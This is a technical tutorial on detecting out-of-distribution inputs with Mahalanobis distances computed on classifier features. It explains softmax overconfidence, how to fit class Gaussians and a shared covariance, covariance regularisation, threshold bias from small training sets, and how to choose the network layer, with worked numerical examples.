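# Mahalanobis distance on classifier features for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

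## What the detector does and the ideas it uses

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, will assign one of those classes to a photograph of a house number. Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs from another source or class are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Mahalanobis-distance detection is a way to detect OOD inputs without retraining the network. It compares the network's internal activations for a new input with those for the training data, and flags the input if it lies far from every class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced this detector for neural classifiers.

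Once the detector flags an input, the system can bring in a human, move to a safe state, or return no prediction, as Müller and Hein (2025) mention in *Mahalanobis++*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that may abstain back to 1970 and separates two grounds for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the input falls in a region where the model cannot label inputs correctly, for instance because two classes overlap there. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training set. The Mahalanobis detector does novelty rejection. It may well pass a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, so a system that must also catch hard but familiar inputs needs a second test.

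Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a rejector that filters inputs before they reach the classifier, which saves computation on the inputs it rejects. The Mahalanobis detector does not save this computation, because it needs the classifier's activations. Like the filter, though, it is something engineers can add to an existing model.

The rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining determine how sure a system should be before it answers. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) sets up a task on CIFAR-10 with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the label is right, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. A system with a trustworthy estimate of p would not need a separate detector, and the classifier does output something that looks like such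 an estimate.

### Why the softmax probability misleads

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities, giving class c the probability exp(f_c) / Σₖ exp(fₖ). Because the exponential grows fast, a modest lead in one logit gives its class a probability near 1. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

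A softmax can give high confidence to an input far from the training data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose a network computes a single number x for each input, and its two classes are equally common and cluster around −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1. The correct probability of the second class is then 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)), which is a softmax. At x = 2, in the middle of the second cluster, this probability is 99.97%. At x = 20 it is even closer to 100%, although x = 20 is eighteen standard deviations from the nearest cluster and far from every training example. The formula correctly identifies the likelier class but doesn't measure whether either class is plausible. The probability of the likelier class rises with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not there are any data there.

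Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, whose units output either their input or zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear map plus a constant in each. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with α and the top probability tends to 1. The result holds for almost every input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear maps in a region. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent this, because the gaps still grow.

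The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values cannot. The overconfidence they measured on ordinary images is less extreme but still bad. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean top probability of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on SVHN photographs of street numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. Those figures are from 2018, but top probabilities still saturate. In *ADS-C* (2026), the median top probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier on ordinary test images is above 0.99999.

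Classifiers are often, but not always, overconfident on inputs far from the training data. In the abstention task with the +1 and −4 rewards, a model trained to predict the reward of each action abstained more often as the images moved away from the training data, because its predictions drifted towards a constant for which abstaining was the best choice. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably dominates the predicted probabilities far from the data. This method changes the classifier, and people who download a large pretrained model usually want to keep it unchanged.

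The standard comparisons are two scores computed from the softmax output. The maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, flags an input when the classifier's top probability falls below a threshold. It works better than the 91% on noise would suggest, because unfamiliar inputs still tend to get somewhat lower top probabilities than familiar ones, and a detector only has to rank the inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the baseline wrongly accepted 34.7% of images from another dataset, and ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3%.

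### Features, means and covariances

The detector uses features, the vectors of activations that each layer produces for an input, rather than the softmax output. The penultimate features, also called pre-logit features, come just before the final classification layer. In the ResNet examined in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020), they are 512 numbers per image. The final layer compresses these into ten logits, and scores computed from the softmax output cannot use any information it discards. Lee and colleagues worked with features because, they argued, unfamiliar inputs stand out better there than in what they called the "label-overfitted" output space.

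To tell whether a feature vector z is unusual, one needs a description of the usual ones. The mean μ is the average vector. The covariance matrix Σ records how the vectors spread around it: each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two features' deviations from their means, which is positive when the two rise and fall together. A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve in many dimensions with that mean and covariance. In d dimensions its density at z is

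p(z) = exp(−½ D(z)) / √((2π)ᵈ det Σ), where D(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance. For a fixed Σ, everything else in the formula is constant, so ranking inputs from smallest to largest distance is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density.

If two features have mean zero, variances 4 and 0.25, and no covariance, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is farther by this measure because the second feature varies less, so a value of 2 is four standard deviations from its mean, compared with one for the first feature. Under a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, the density at the second point is about 1,800 times lower than at the first.

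The same thing happens when the narrow direction does not line up with an axis. Suppose both features have variance 2.125 and their covariance is 1.875, so that they nearly always move together. The point (1.41, −1.41) is ordinary in each feature on its own, since each has a standard deviation of about 1.46. But its two features have opposite signs, which is rare in the data, and its Mahalanobis distance is again 16. The point (1.41, 1.41) has distance 1.

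The general form behind both examples uses the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the principal directions of the data: perpendicular axes along which the features vary without any covariance. Write Σ = UΛUᵀ, with the directions uᵢ as the columns of U and the variances λᵢ on the diagonal of Λ. The inverse is then UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ. If yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(z − μ) is the deviation of the input along direction i, substitution gives

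D(z) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where Σᵢ means a sum over the directions. Each squared deviation counts in proportion to how little the training data vary that way. A deviation of 0.1 adds 0.0025 to the distance along a direction with variance 4, and it adds 100 along a direction with variance 0.0001. Euclidean distance treats the two alike. Most of what is peculiar about the detector, good and bad, comes from this division by small numbers.

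Each term of the sum averages 1 over the data used to estimate μ and Σ, so the average distance equals the number of dimensions. A distance of 16 is therefore large with two features but very small with 512.

The detector uses one mean per class and a shared covariance that describes the spread around all the means. The Mahalanobis score of an input is its smallest distance to any class mean.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. Lee and colleagues negate the distance and call the result a confidence, so larger values mean a more familiar input, and Müller and Hein do the same. From here on, distances are always squared and the score is the distance itself, so higher means less familiar. Some papers also take a square root, as in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023). That leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged, but it would change the result of subtracting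 one distance from another.

### Near and far, and two ways to grade a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Such inputs are called near-OOD. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the usual near-OOD test is CIFAR-10, whose photographs have the same size and style but show other classes. Far-OOD inputs differ plainly from the training data, as images of street numbers do for the same model. The line between near and far is a matter of judgement. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) draws it by how similar the inputs are in meaning to the training set.

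AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 2, 4, 5 and 9, and two OOD inputs score 7 and 15. Of the eight possible pairs, the OOD input scores higher in seven, because 15 is higher than all four in-distribution scores and 7 is higher than three of them. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%. Uninformative scores would give 50%.

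FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs score 1 through 20, so a threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of them. If three of ten OOD inputs score 19 or lower, the FPR95 is 30%. Older papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, report the share of OOD inputs rejected at that threshold as "TNR at 95% TPR", which equals 100% minus FPR95.

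A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most out-of-distribution inputs at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images. *MahaVar* (2026) reports results for the Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The AUROC was 86.6%, but the FPR95 was 98.4%, so the detector accepted nearly every digit at that threshold. This can happen if the digits score higher than most CIFAR-10 images but lower than the most unusual 5% of them.

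When computing AUROC, Lee and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positive class, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that AUROC stays the same if you both swap the positive class and flip the sign of the score. Doing only one turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%, so an AUROC far below 50% is a reason to check the sign first.

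### Where the method came from

Lee and colleagues presented the detector at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They started from a known statistical result: if each class is Gaussian and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax. They conjectured that the features of an ordinary softmax classifier might follow such Gaussians, though the result does not imply this. They extended the plain score with a small input perturbation, similar to ODIN's, and a weighted sum of scores from several layers.

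Their step-by-step comparison used a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with street numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The baseline, maximum softmax probability, had an AUROC of 89.9%, the plain Mahalanobis score 93.9%, and ODIN 96.7%. But they had tuned ODIN on a sample of the same street numbers it was tested on. When they tuned it instead on adversarial images (test images altered to fool the classifier), its AUROC fell to 86.5%.

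Whether the Mahalanobis score beats the maximum softmax probability baseline depends on the model. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, *MahaVar* reports an AUROC of 88.1% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 89.9% for the baseline, averaged over six out-of-distribution datasets.

Someone building the detector now first fits the class means and the shared covariance, then chooses which layer to use. The two additions from 2018 are optional, and Müller and Hein note that most later work uses only the penultimate features. Before choosing a correction, it helps to know which principal directions reveal unfamiliar inputs. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the main correction for near-OOD inputs, which subtracts a second distance that ignores the class labels. The builder then checks how far the features depart from a shared-covariance Gaussian,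 may rescale them to length one, and decides whether the model suits the method. The last steps are to set the threshold and test the detector on unfamiliar data not used for tuning.

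## Fitting the class Gaussians and computing the score

The statistical result that Lee and colleagues started from takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose class c makes up a share β_c of the data, and its feature vectors z follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, with the same Σ for every class. Write D_c(z) for the Mahalanobis distance from z to μ_c. The normalising constants of the Gaussians depend only on Σ, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the probability of class c given z is

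P(c | z) = β_c exp(−½ D_c(z)) / Σₖ βₖ exp(−½ Dₖ(z)).

Multiplying out the distance gives

D_c(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2 μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels as well. What remains is a softmax over the logits w_cᵀz + b_c, with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c.

This is exactly the form of a network's final layer.

The earlier example with two uncorrelated features shows what information the cancellation loses. Suppose class A has mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, and an equally common class B has mean (6, 0) and the same covariance. Then w_A = (0, 0), b_A = 0, w_B = (1.5, 0) and b_B = −4.5, so the probability of B is 1 / (1 + exp(4.5 − 1.5 z₁)), which doesn't depend on the second feature. The points (6, 0), (6, 2) and (6, 100) all get a probability of 98.9% for class B, although their squared Mahalanobis distances to B are 0, 16 and 40,000.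 The Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, so it can show that an input is far from both classes.

A network can end in a softmax without having Gaussian features, so the converse of this result is false. The softmax gives the class probabilities for each z but does not restrict how z is distributed. For example, the one-feature classifier from the previous section gives the second class the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). If the inputs are uniform between −3 and 3 and each label is drawn with that probability, the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. But the density of the second class is almost flat from x = 1 to x = 3 and close to zero below −1, so it is not Gaussian. The probabilities would also be right for any other distribution of inputs if the labels were drawn the same way. Whether a network's features are Gaussian therefore has to be tested on real features.

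The final layer does not determine Σ either. With ten classes and 512 features, the layer has only 5,130 parameters, while Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, so the builder has to estimate Σ from the training data.

### The procedure

1. Run every training input through the trained network in evaluation mode, with dropout off and normalisation statistics frozen. Store its feature vector zᵢ and its label yᵢ.
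2. For each class, average the vectors of its N_c training inputs to get the estimated mean μ̂_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and pool the results from all N inputs into one matrix: Σ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ̂_yᵢ)(zᵢ − μ̂_yᵢ)ᵀ.
4. Factorise Σ̂ as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal (the Cholesky factorisation).
5. For a new input, compute the distance to every class mean. The smallest is the score.

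These formulas are the maximum-likelihood estimates that Lee and colleagues used in 2018, and *MahaVar* (2026) pools the deviations from the class means in the same way.

A common mistake at step 3 is to pass the raw features to a library's covariance function, which subtracts the overall mean instead of the class means. Σ̂ then includes the spread between classes. In the example with classes A and B, the variance of the first feature would be 13 instead of 4, and the distance from the point (10, 0) to B would be 1.2 instead of 4.

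With the factor L, scoring takes little computation. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance equals an ordinary squared Euclidean distance after a whitening transform, a linear map that removes the correlations between features and gives each a variance of 1. Solving Lv = z for v applies such a transform to z. One whitens the class means in advance, then whitens each new input once and compares it with them directly. In the two-feature example, whitening divides the first feature by 2 and the second by 0.5. Class A stays at (0, 0), B moves to (3, 0), and the point (0, 2) moves to (0, 4). Its distances are 16 to A and 25 to B, so its score is 16. The point (3, 0) moves to (1.5, 0), which is 2.25 from both means. The classifier is evenly split on this point, but the point's score is low because the input, though ambiguous, resembles the training data.

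With 512 features and 100 classes, whitening an input takes about 131,000 multiplications, and comparing it with the class means takes about 51,000. Multiplying by the full inverse covariance matrix separately for each class takes 26 million. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the first method takes about 4 million multiplications and the second about 4 billion. The open-source library pytorch-ood uses the slower method (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*).

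The stored detector is small. At 512 features and 100 classes, the covariance takes 2.1 MB in double precision and the means 0.4 MB. The fit needs about 13 billion multiplications to form Σ̂ from 50,000 inputs and 45 million to factorise it. The training features themselves can be the larger burden: 1.28 million vectors of 2,048 single-precision numbers fill about 10 GB. A builder can avoid storing them by keeping running totals of the count and the sum of z for each class, plus the sum of zzᵀ over all inputs, because

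Σ̂ = (1/N) (Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ − Σ_c N_c μ̂_c μ̂_cᵀ).

This subtracts two large and nearly equal matrices, so it needs double precision.

The memory needed for a covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features, and the time to factorise it grows with the cube. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) used a network that outlines lesions in scans. The network produced too many raw features to estimate the covariance in acceptable time. With the features reduced to about 10,000 dimensions, the estimate took at most a few minutes on a desktop processor, but times rose abruptly beyond that size.

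Implementations also scale the score differently. pytorch-ood sums the products in step 3 without dividing by N and halves the resulting distance, so its score is D/(2N). With 50,000 training inputs, a distance of 512 gives a score of about 0.005. This doesn't change the ranking of inputs, but a threshold taken from another implementation won't work. The library also adds 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal before inverting the matrix. Because the matrix is an undivided sum, this is equivalent to adding only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the diagonal of the covariance for the same 50,000 inputs.

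### Why all classes share one covariance

A covariance matrix estimated from n vectors around their own mean has rank at most n − 1, so it has nonzero variance in at most n − 1 independent directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 512 features, a separate covariance for each class would be singular, with zero variance in some directions and no inverse. Centring each class on its own mean and then pooling all N images from the C classes raises the limit to N − C, here 49,900. Separate covariances would also require estimating 13 million numbers from 50,000 images.

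With separate covariances, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z would also no longer cancel, so the link to the softmax would be lost. The distance alone would no longer rank inputs by density, because a class with a wide spread gives small distances over a large region. We would have to add the log-determinant of that class's covariance to correct for this.

The shared covariance Σ̂ is an average over classes, so the detector accepts too many inputs around tightly clustered classes and rejects too many around widely spread ones. Comparing class covariances can show how much this matters, but the estimates differ through sampling error even when the true covariance is the same. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this comparison for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and simulates the differences that sampling error alone would produce as a baseline.

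### When the covariance has no usable inverse

Even after pooling, Σ̂ may not be invertible, because there may be fewer training inputs than features, or some features may be constant or linear combinations of others. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) computed covariances at four depths of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They had enough data, with 50,000 training images and between 24 and 342 features. The condition numbers, which measure how much inversion can magnify small errors, were 2.8 × 10¹⁰, 3.5 × 10⁶, 3.1 × 10⁵ and 3.5 × 10²¹. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so a computed inverse at the last of these layers is meaningless in some directions. Gomes and colleagues attributed this to most variances there being close to zero.

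**Pseudo-inverse.** With principal directions uᵢ and variances λᵢ, the pseudo-inverse is

Σ⁺ = Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ / λᵢ, summed only over directions where λᵢ exceeds a small cutoff.

The pseudo-inverse always exists, and Gomes and colleagues describe it as the usual fallback, but it ignores deviations along the directions it leaves out. If a feature never varied in training and an unfamiliar input changes it, the change adds nothing to the distance, though it should be strong evidence that the input is out of distribution. A direction whose variance is just above the cutoff can instead add too much. With a variance of 10⁻¹², a deviation of 0.001 adds a million to the squared distance. Tiny changes in the cutoff can therefore move an input's distance from one extreme to the other.

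With fewer training inputs than features, the pseudo-inverse can put every training input at the same distance from its own class mean. For example, with 768 features and 60 training inputs, five in each of twelve classes, every distance is exactly N(1 − 1/N_c) = 48, barring coincidences in the data. The fit then contains no information about which training inputs are typical.

**Ridge term.** Adding a small constant ε to every variance gives Σ̂ + εI, where I is the identity matrix. The distance becomes

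D(z) = Σᵢ yᵢ² / (λᵢ + ε),

where yᵢ is the deviation along direction i, so no direction can have a weight above 1/ε. In the earlier example, a deviation of 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.0001 added 100 to the distance. With ε = 0.001 it adds 9.1, and the contribution of a direction with variance 4 barely changes. Since small-variance directions may carry much of the evidence about unfamiliar inputs, a larger ε is not automatically safer.

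**Shrinkage.** This method mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α λ̄ I, where λ̄ = tr(Σ̂)/d is the average variance over the d directions.

Each variance λᵢ becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄, which moves it toward the mean variance λ̄ and leaves the total unchanged. Even a modest α can greatly increase the smallest variances. If two directions have variances 4 and 0.0001 and α is 0.1, the small variance becomes about 0.2, and a deviation of 0.1 along it adds about 0.05 to the squared distance instead of 100.

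Ledoit and Wolf showed in 2004 how to choose α from the data. Their value minimises the expected squared error between Σ_α and the true covariance. With xᵢ for the centred feature vectors and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared entries of a matrix, the estimate is

α̂ = min(1, b²/δ²), where b² = (1/N²) Σᵢ ‖xᵢxᵢᵀ − Σ̂‖² and δ² = ‖Σ̂ − λ̄I‖².

The numerator estimates the sampling noise in Σ̂ and falls roughly as 1/N. The denominator measures how far Σ̂ is from having equal variance in all directions. A large training set therefore leads to almost no shrinkage. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) used this estimator to fit a Gaussian to features of normal images, because the sample covariance is well-conditioned only when the dimension is much smaller than the number of samples.

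An experiment on text shows how much these choices matter when data are scarce. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on five example sentences per class to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant. The detector had to flag requests outside those classes. The table gives the AUROC for several ways of estimating the covariance of the 768 features, averaged over 20 random draws of the training sentences.

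| Dataset | Points for covariance | Pseudo-inverse | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf | Variances only | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

With 15 to 60 points, the pseudo-inverse falls well below the softmax baseline, and shrinkage brings the detector back above it. The two methods score nearly the same with 750 points, and with ten sentences per class on CLINC150 (1,500 points) the pseudo-inverse scores 96.07 and shrinkage 96.05. Setting all covariances between features to zero (the "variances only" column) did about as well as shrinkage, probably because so few points reveal little about how features vary together. With more data, ignoring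 the covariances loses useful information. In the earlier example of two features that nearly always move together, the point (1.41, −1.41) has distance 16, but it would have distance 1.9 without the covariance.

In another test, Talur and colleagues kept the model trained on five sentences per class and varied only the data used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC on ROSTD rose from 85.0 with 60 points to 98.9 with about 30,000. Most of that gain was already present at 400 points, where the covariance matrix of the 768 features is still singular, so the lack of an inverse cannot fully explain the lower AUROC with less data. Nearly all of the extra points were sentences the model had not trained on, so their features may be more like those of new inputs. The paper's covariance formula also subtracts the overall mean, so it includes the spread between classes.

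*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) still uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to fit a single Gaussian, but notes that shrinkage can only partly help when the useful signal lies along high-variance directions. Shrinkage is a sensible default even for a classifier with tens of thousands of training inputs and a few hundred features, though it will change little there. With a small dataset, it can determine whether the detector works.

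### How the training set's size shifts the distances

Even when the covariance is invertible, the distances can be misleading because the class means and covariance were fitted to the training inputs. As with a single Gaussian, the squared distances from the training inputs to their own class means average exactly d, the number of features.

New inputs from the same classes lie farther out, for two reasons. The estimated mean μ̂_c has an error of its own with covariance Σ/N_c, so the deviation z − μ̂_c has covariance (1 + 1/N_c)Σ. And Σ̂ tends to be too small in the directions where the training sample happened to vary little, so its inverse is too large. For Gaussian data, a standard result on the Wishart distribution (the distribution of a sample covariance) gives the average of Σ̂⁻¹ as N/(N − C − d − 1) times Σ⁻¹. Together these give a held-out distance to the correct class mean of about

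d · N/(N − C − d − 1) · (1 + 1/N_c).

With 512 features, 100 equally large classes and 50,000 training inputs, the squared distance averages 512 on the training inputs and 519 on held-out inputs. With 5,000 training inputs, the training average is still 512, but the held-out average is 595. Squared distances for a single Gaussian have a standard deviation of about √(2d) = 32, where d is the number of features, so the gap between the two averages is about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first case and more than two and a half in the second.

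A builder should set the threshold on inputs that were not used to fit the Gaussians. Suppose the builder instead sets it to accept 95% of the training inputs, measuring each against its own class. By the same Gaussian calculation, a detector fitted on 50,000 inputs would then reject about 8% of new in-distribution inputs instead of 5%, and one fitted on 5,000 would reject about 80%. The gap is probably larger in real networks than this calculation gives, because the network has also trained on the inputs used for the fit and may place them closer to their class means.

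The average distance for held-out inputs grows sharply as the number of training inputs falls toward the number of features. With 700 training inputs, 100 classes and 512 features, the estimated covariance Σ̂ is still invertible, but held-out distances average about 4,700, nine times the training average.

The estimation error differs between directions, so it can change the ranking of inputs, whereas scaling every distance by a common factor would not. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions. The variances estimated from 5,000 inputs would then range from about 0.45 to 1.7, and those from 50,000 inputs from about 0.8 to 1.2. With the smaller sample, the detector by chance gives some directions more than twice the correct weight and others little more than half. Shrinkage pulls the estimated variances towards their average, which is why it helps even when Σ̂ has an inverse.

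### Classifying with the same distances

The class with the smallest distance also serves as a prediction. To support their Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues showed that this nearest-class-mean rule matched the test accuracy of the same 34-layer ResNet's softmax layer, which was 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 78.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.7% on SVHN. This was notable in 2018 because classifiers that model each class's distribution usually do much worse than softmax classifiers when both are trained from scratch. *ReMaD* still assigns familiar inputs to the nearest class.

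The result is weaker evidence for the detector than it looks. Comparing the distances to two classes cancels zᵀΣ⁻¹z, as the softmax does, but detection depends on that term. In the two-feature example, the rule would classify equally well with any distribution of the second feature, as long as that feature had the same distribution in both classes and was uncorrelated with the first. High accuracy shows that the class means and the shared covariance separate the known classes, but not that densities fall off like a Gaussian's away from those classes.

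Nearest-mean accuracy is a useful test of the code. If it is far below the softmax accuracy, the cause may be mismatched labels, features from the wrong layer or a network left in training mode. The nearest-mean rule assumes equally common classes. The rule for unequal classes subtracts 2 log β_c from each distance, where β_c is the class's frequency, so a class ten times rarer than another has 4.6 more added to its distance.

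The same statistics allow a builder to add a class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues compute the mean μ̂_new and covariance Σ̂_new of the new class's features, keep the old means, and update the shared covariance to

Σ̂ ← C/(C + 1) · Σ̂ + 1/(C + 1) · Σ̂_new.

This gives every class equal weight, and agrees with the pooled formula only if all classes have the same number of examples. If the old classes have 500 examples each and the new one has 20, the rule gives the new covariance a weight of 1/101, about 25 times its share of the data. The pooled version is

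Σ̂ ← (N Σ̂ + N_new Σ̂_new) / (N + N_new).

The difference is small for a single new class. After fifty such classes, though, there would be 1,000 new examples alongside the original 50,000. The equal-weight rule would give the new examples a third of the weight in the covariance, while pooling would give them 2%. Both rules change the covariance, so the factorisation and the whitened means need recomputing.

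Lee and colleagues tested the update by starting with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and adding the rest one at a time. They measured the area under a curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones, which is not the AUROC used for detection. Their method scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on a limited store of old examples and 32.9% for a nearest-mean rule with Euclidean distance. When they added 100 ImageNet classes to a model trained on all CIFAR-100 classes, the scores were 22.1%, 15.6% and 17.1%, respectively. The method's lead over the Euclidean rule supports using the covariance, but the low scores in the second test suggest that features learned on one set of classes separate others only moderately well.

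Adding classes affects detection because the score is a minimum over classes. If the covariance is unchanged, a new mean can lower the score but never raise it. In experiments by Talur and colleagues, going from 3 to 20 known classes reduced the distance from an unfamiliar request to the nearest class mean by 20%, and with all 150 classes the average distance between familiar and unfamiliar requests was 37% smaller.

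### Without class labels

Some models have no classes, and sometimes the training labels are unavailable. If the model is a classifier and only the labels are missing, its predictions on the training inputs can replace them, though its mistakes add some spread to the fitted Gaussians.

A simpler option is to fit a single Gaussian with the overall mean μ₀ and overall covariance Σ₀ of the features. The distance to it is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) lists as a standard variant beside the class-based score. The Covid-19 segmentation detector used a single Gaussian fitted to features of image patches. A single Gaussian can miss outliers that lie between classes. If class A is centered at (0, 0) and class B at (20, 0), with the variances from before, the midpoint (10, 0) is five standard deviations from either class and has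 a class-based score of 25, but its marginal distance is 0 because it lies at the overall mean.

Clustering the features keeps some of the class structure. In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) fit a Gaussian mixture with K clusters, compute each cluster's mean and covariance, and take the smallest distance to any cluster. To avoid choosing K, they average the scores over several values. K-means clustering did worse because it fits spherical clusters and missed unfamiliar inputs near a cluster's edge. They also changed the brightness of bone X-rays given to a network that predicted sex, and measured how well each score detected the change. Averaged over brightness levels, the AUROC was 82.0% for the score averaged over values of K, 81.7% for eight clusters, 82.1% for the ordinary score with class labels, and 67.8% for the maximum softmax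 probability.

Labels therefore added almost nothing in that test, though it had only two classes and one kind of change. Because each cluster has its own covariance, every cluster needs either many more training inputs than features or shrinkage. The distances to different clusters also lack the common scale that a shared covariance gives. When data is scarce, one can cluster the features, treat the cluster numbers as labels in the five steps above, and pool the centred vectors of all clusters into one covariance.

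## Choosing the network layer

The builder can fit the detector to the features of any layer and has to choose one, and the choice can decide whether the detector works. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports that, for a chest X-ray classifier, computing the score at an intermediate layer instead of the penultimate one raised the AUROC for scans with pacemakers from 57.1% to 75.1%. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that layer by testing on the pacemaker scans, which a builder can't do without knowing what anomalies will turn up.

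### What changes with depth

The first layers of an image classifier respond to small patches of the image, so their features record edges, colours and fine texture. These vary with lighting, sharpness and camera noise, and overlap heavily between classes. Each later layer combines responses over a larger area, and training pushes the later layers towards whatever separates the classes. At the penultimate layer, inputs of one class lie close together, and much of the variation that doesn't affect the label has shrunk or disappeared. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MM++* that a drawback of this compression, known as neural collapse, is that unfamiliar inputs can also end up near the class means.

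A small example shows why neither early nor late layers are always better. Suppose an early layer produces a texture feature and a shape feature, each with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Two classes have the same average texture, but their average shape values are 0 and 4. A later layer drops texture and keeps shape, with the same class averages but a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class.

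- An input with a shape of exactly 0 and a texture ten standard deviations from average has a squared distance of 100 at the early layer and 0 at the later one.
- An input with average texture and a shape of 2, halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of 1 at the early layer and 100 at the later one.

The first input is like a familiar object photographed through a dirty lens, and the second is like a new kind of object photographed normally. The early layer contains all the information needed to detect the second input, because the network computes the later layer from it. But features within each class vary too much at the early layer for a Gaussian fit there to detect that the input is unusual.

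### Turning a layer's output into one vector

A convolutional layer doesn't output a vector. It outputs a map with F channels, each holding one activation for every position on an H × W grid. The usual way to get a vector is to average each channel over all positions:

z_f = (1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ h_f(i, j).

In 2018, Lee and colleagues averaged each channel over its spatial positions to save computation. A map with 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid has 16,384 activations, whose covariance matrix has about 134 million distinct entries. Averaging reduces these to 256 features and 32,896 entries. In a ResNet, the penultimate features are already channel averages, so the choice of whether to average arises only for earlier layers.

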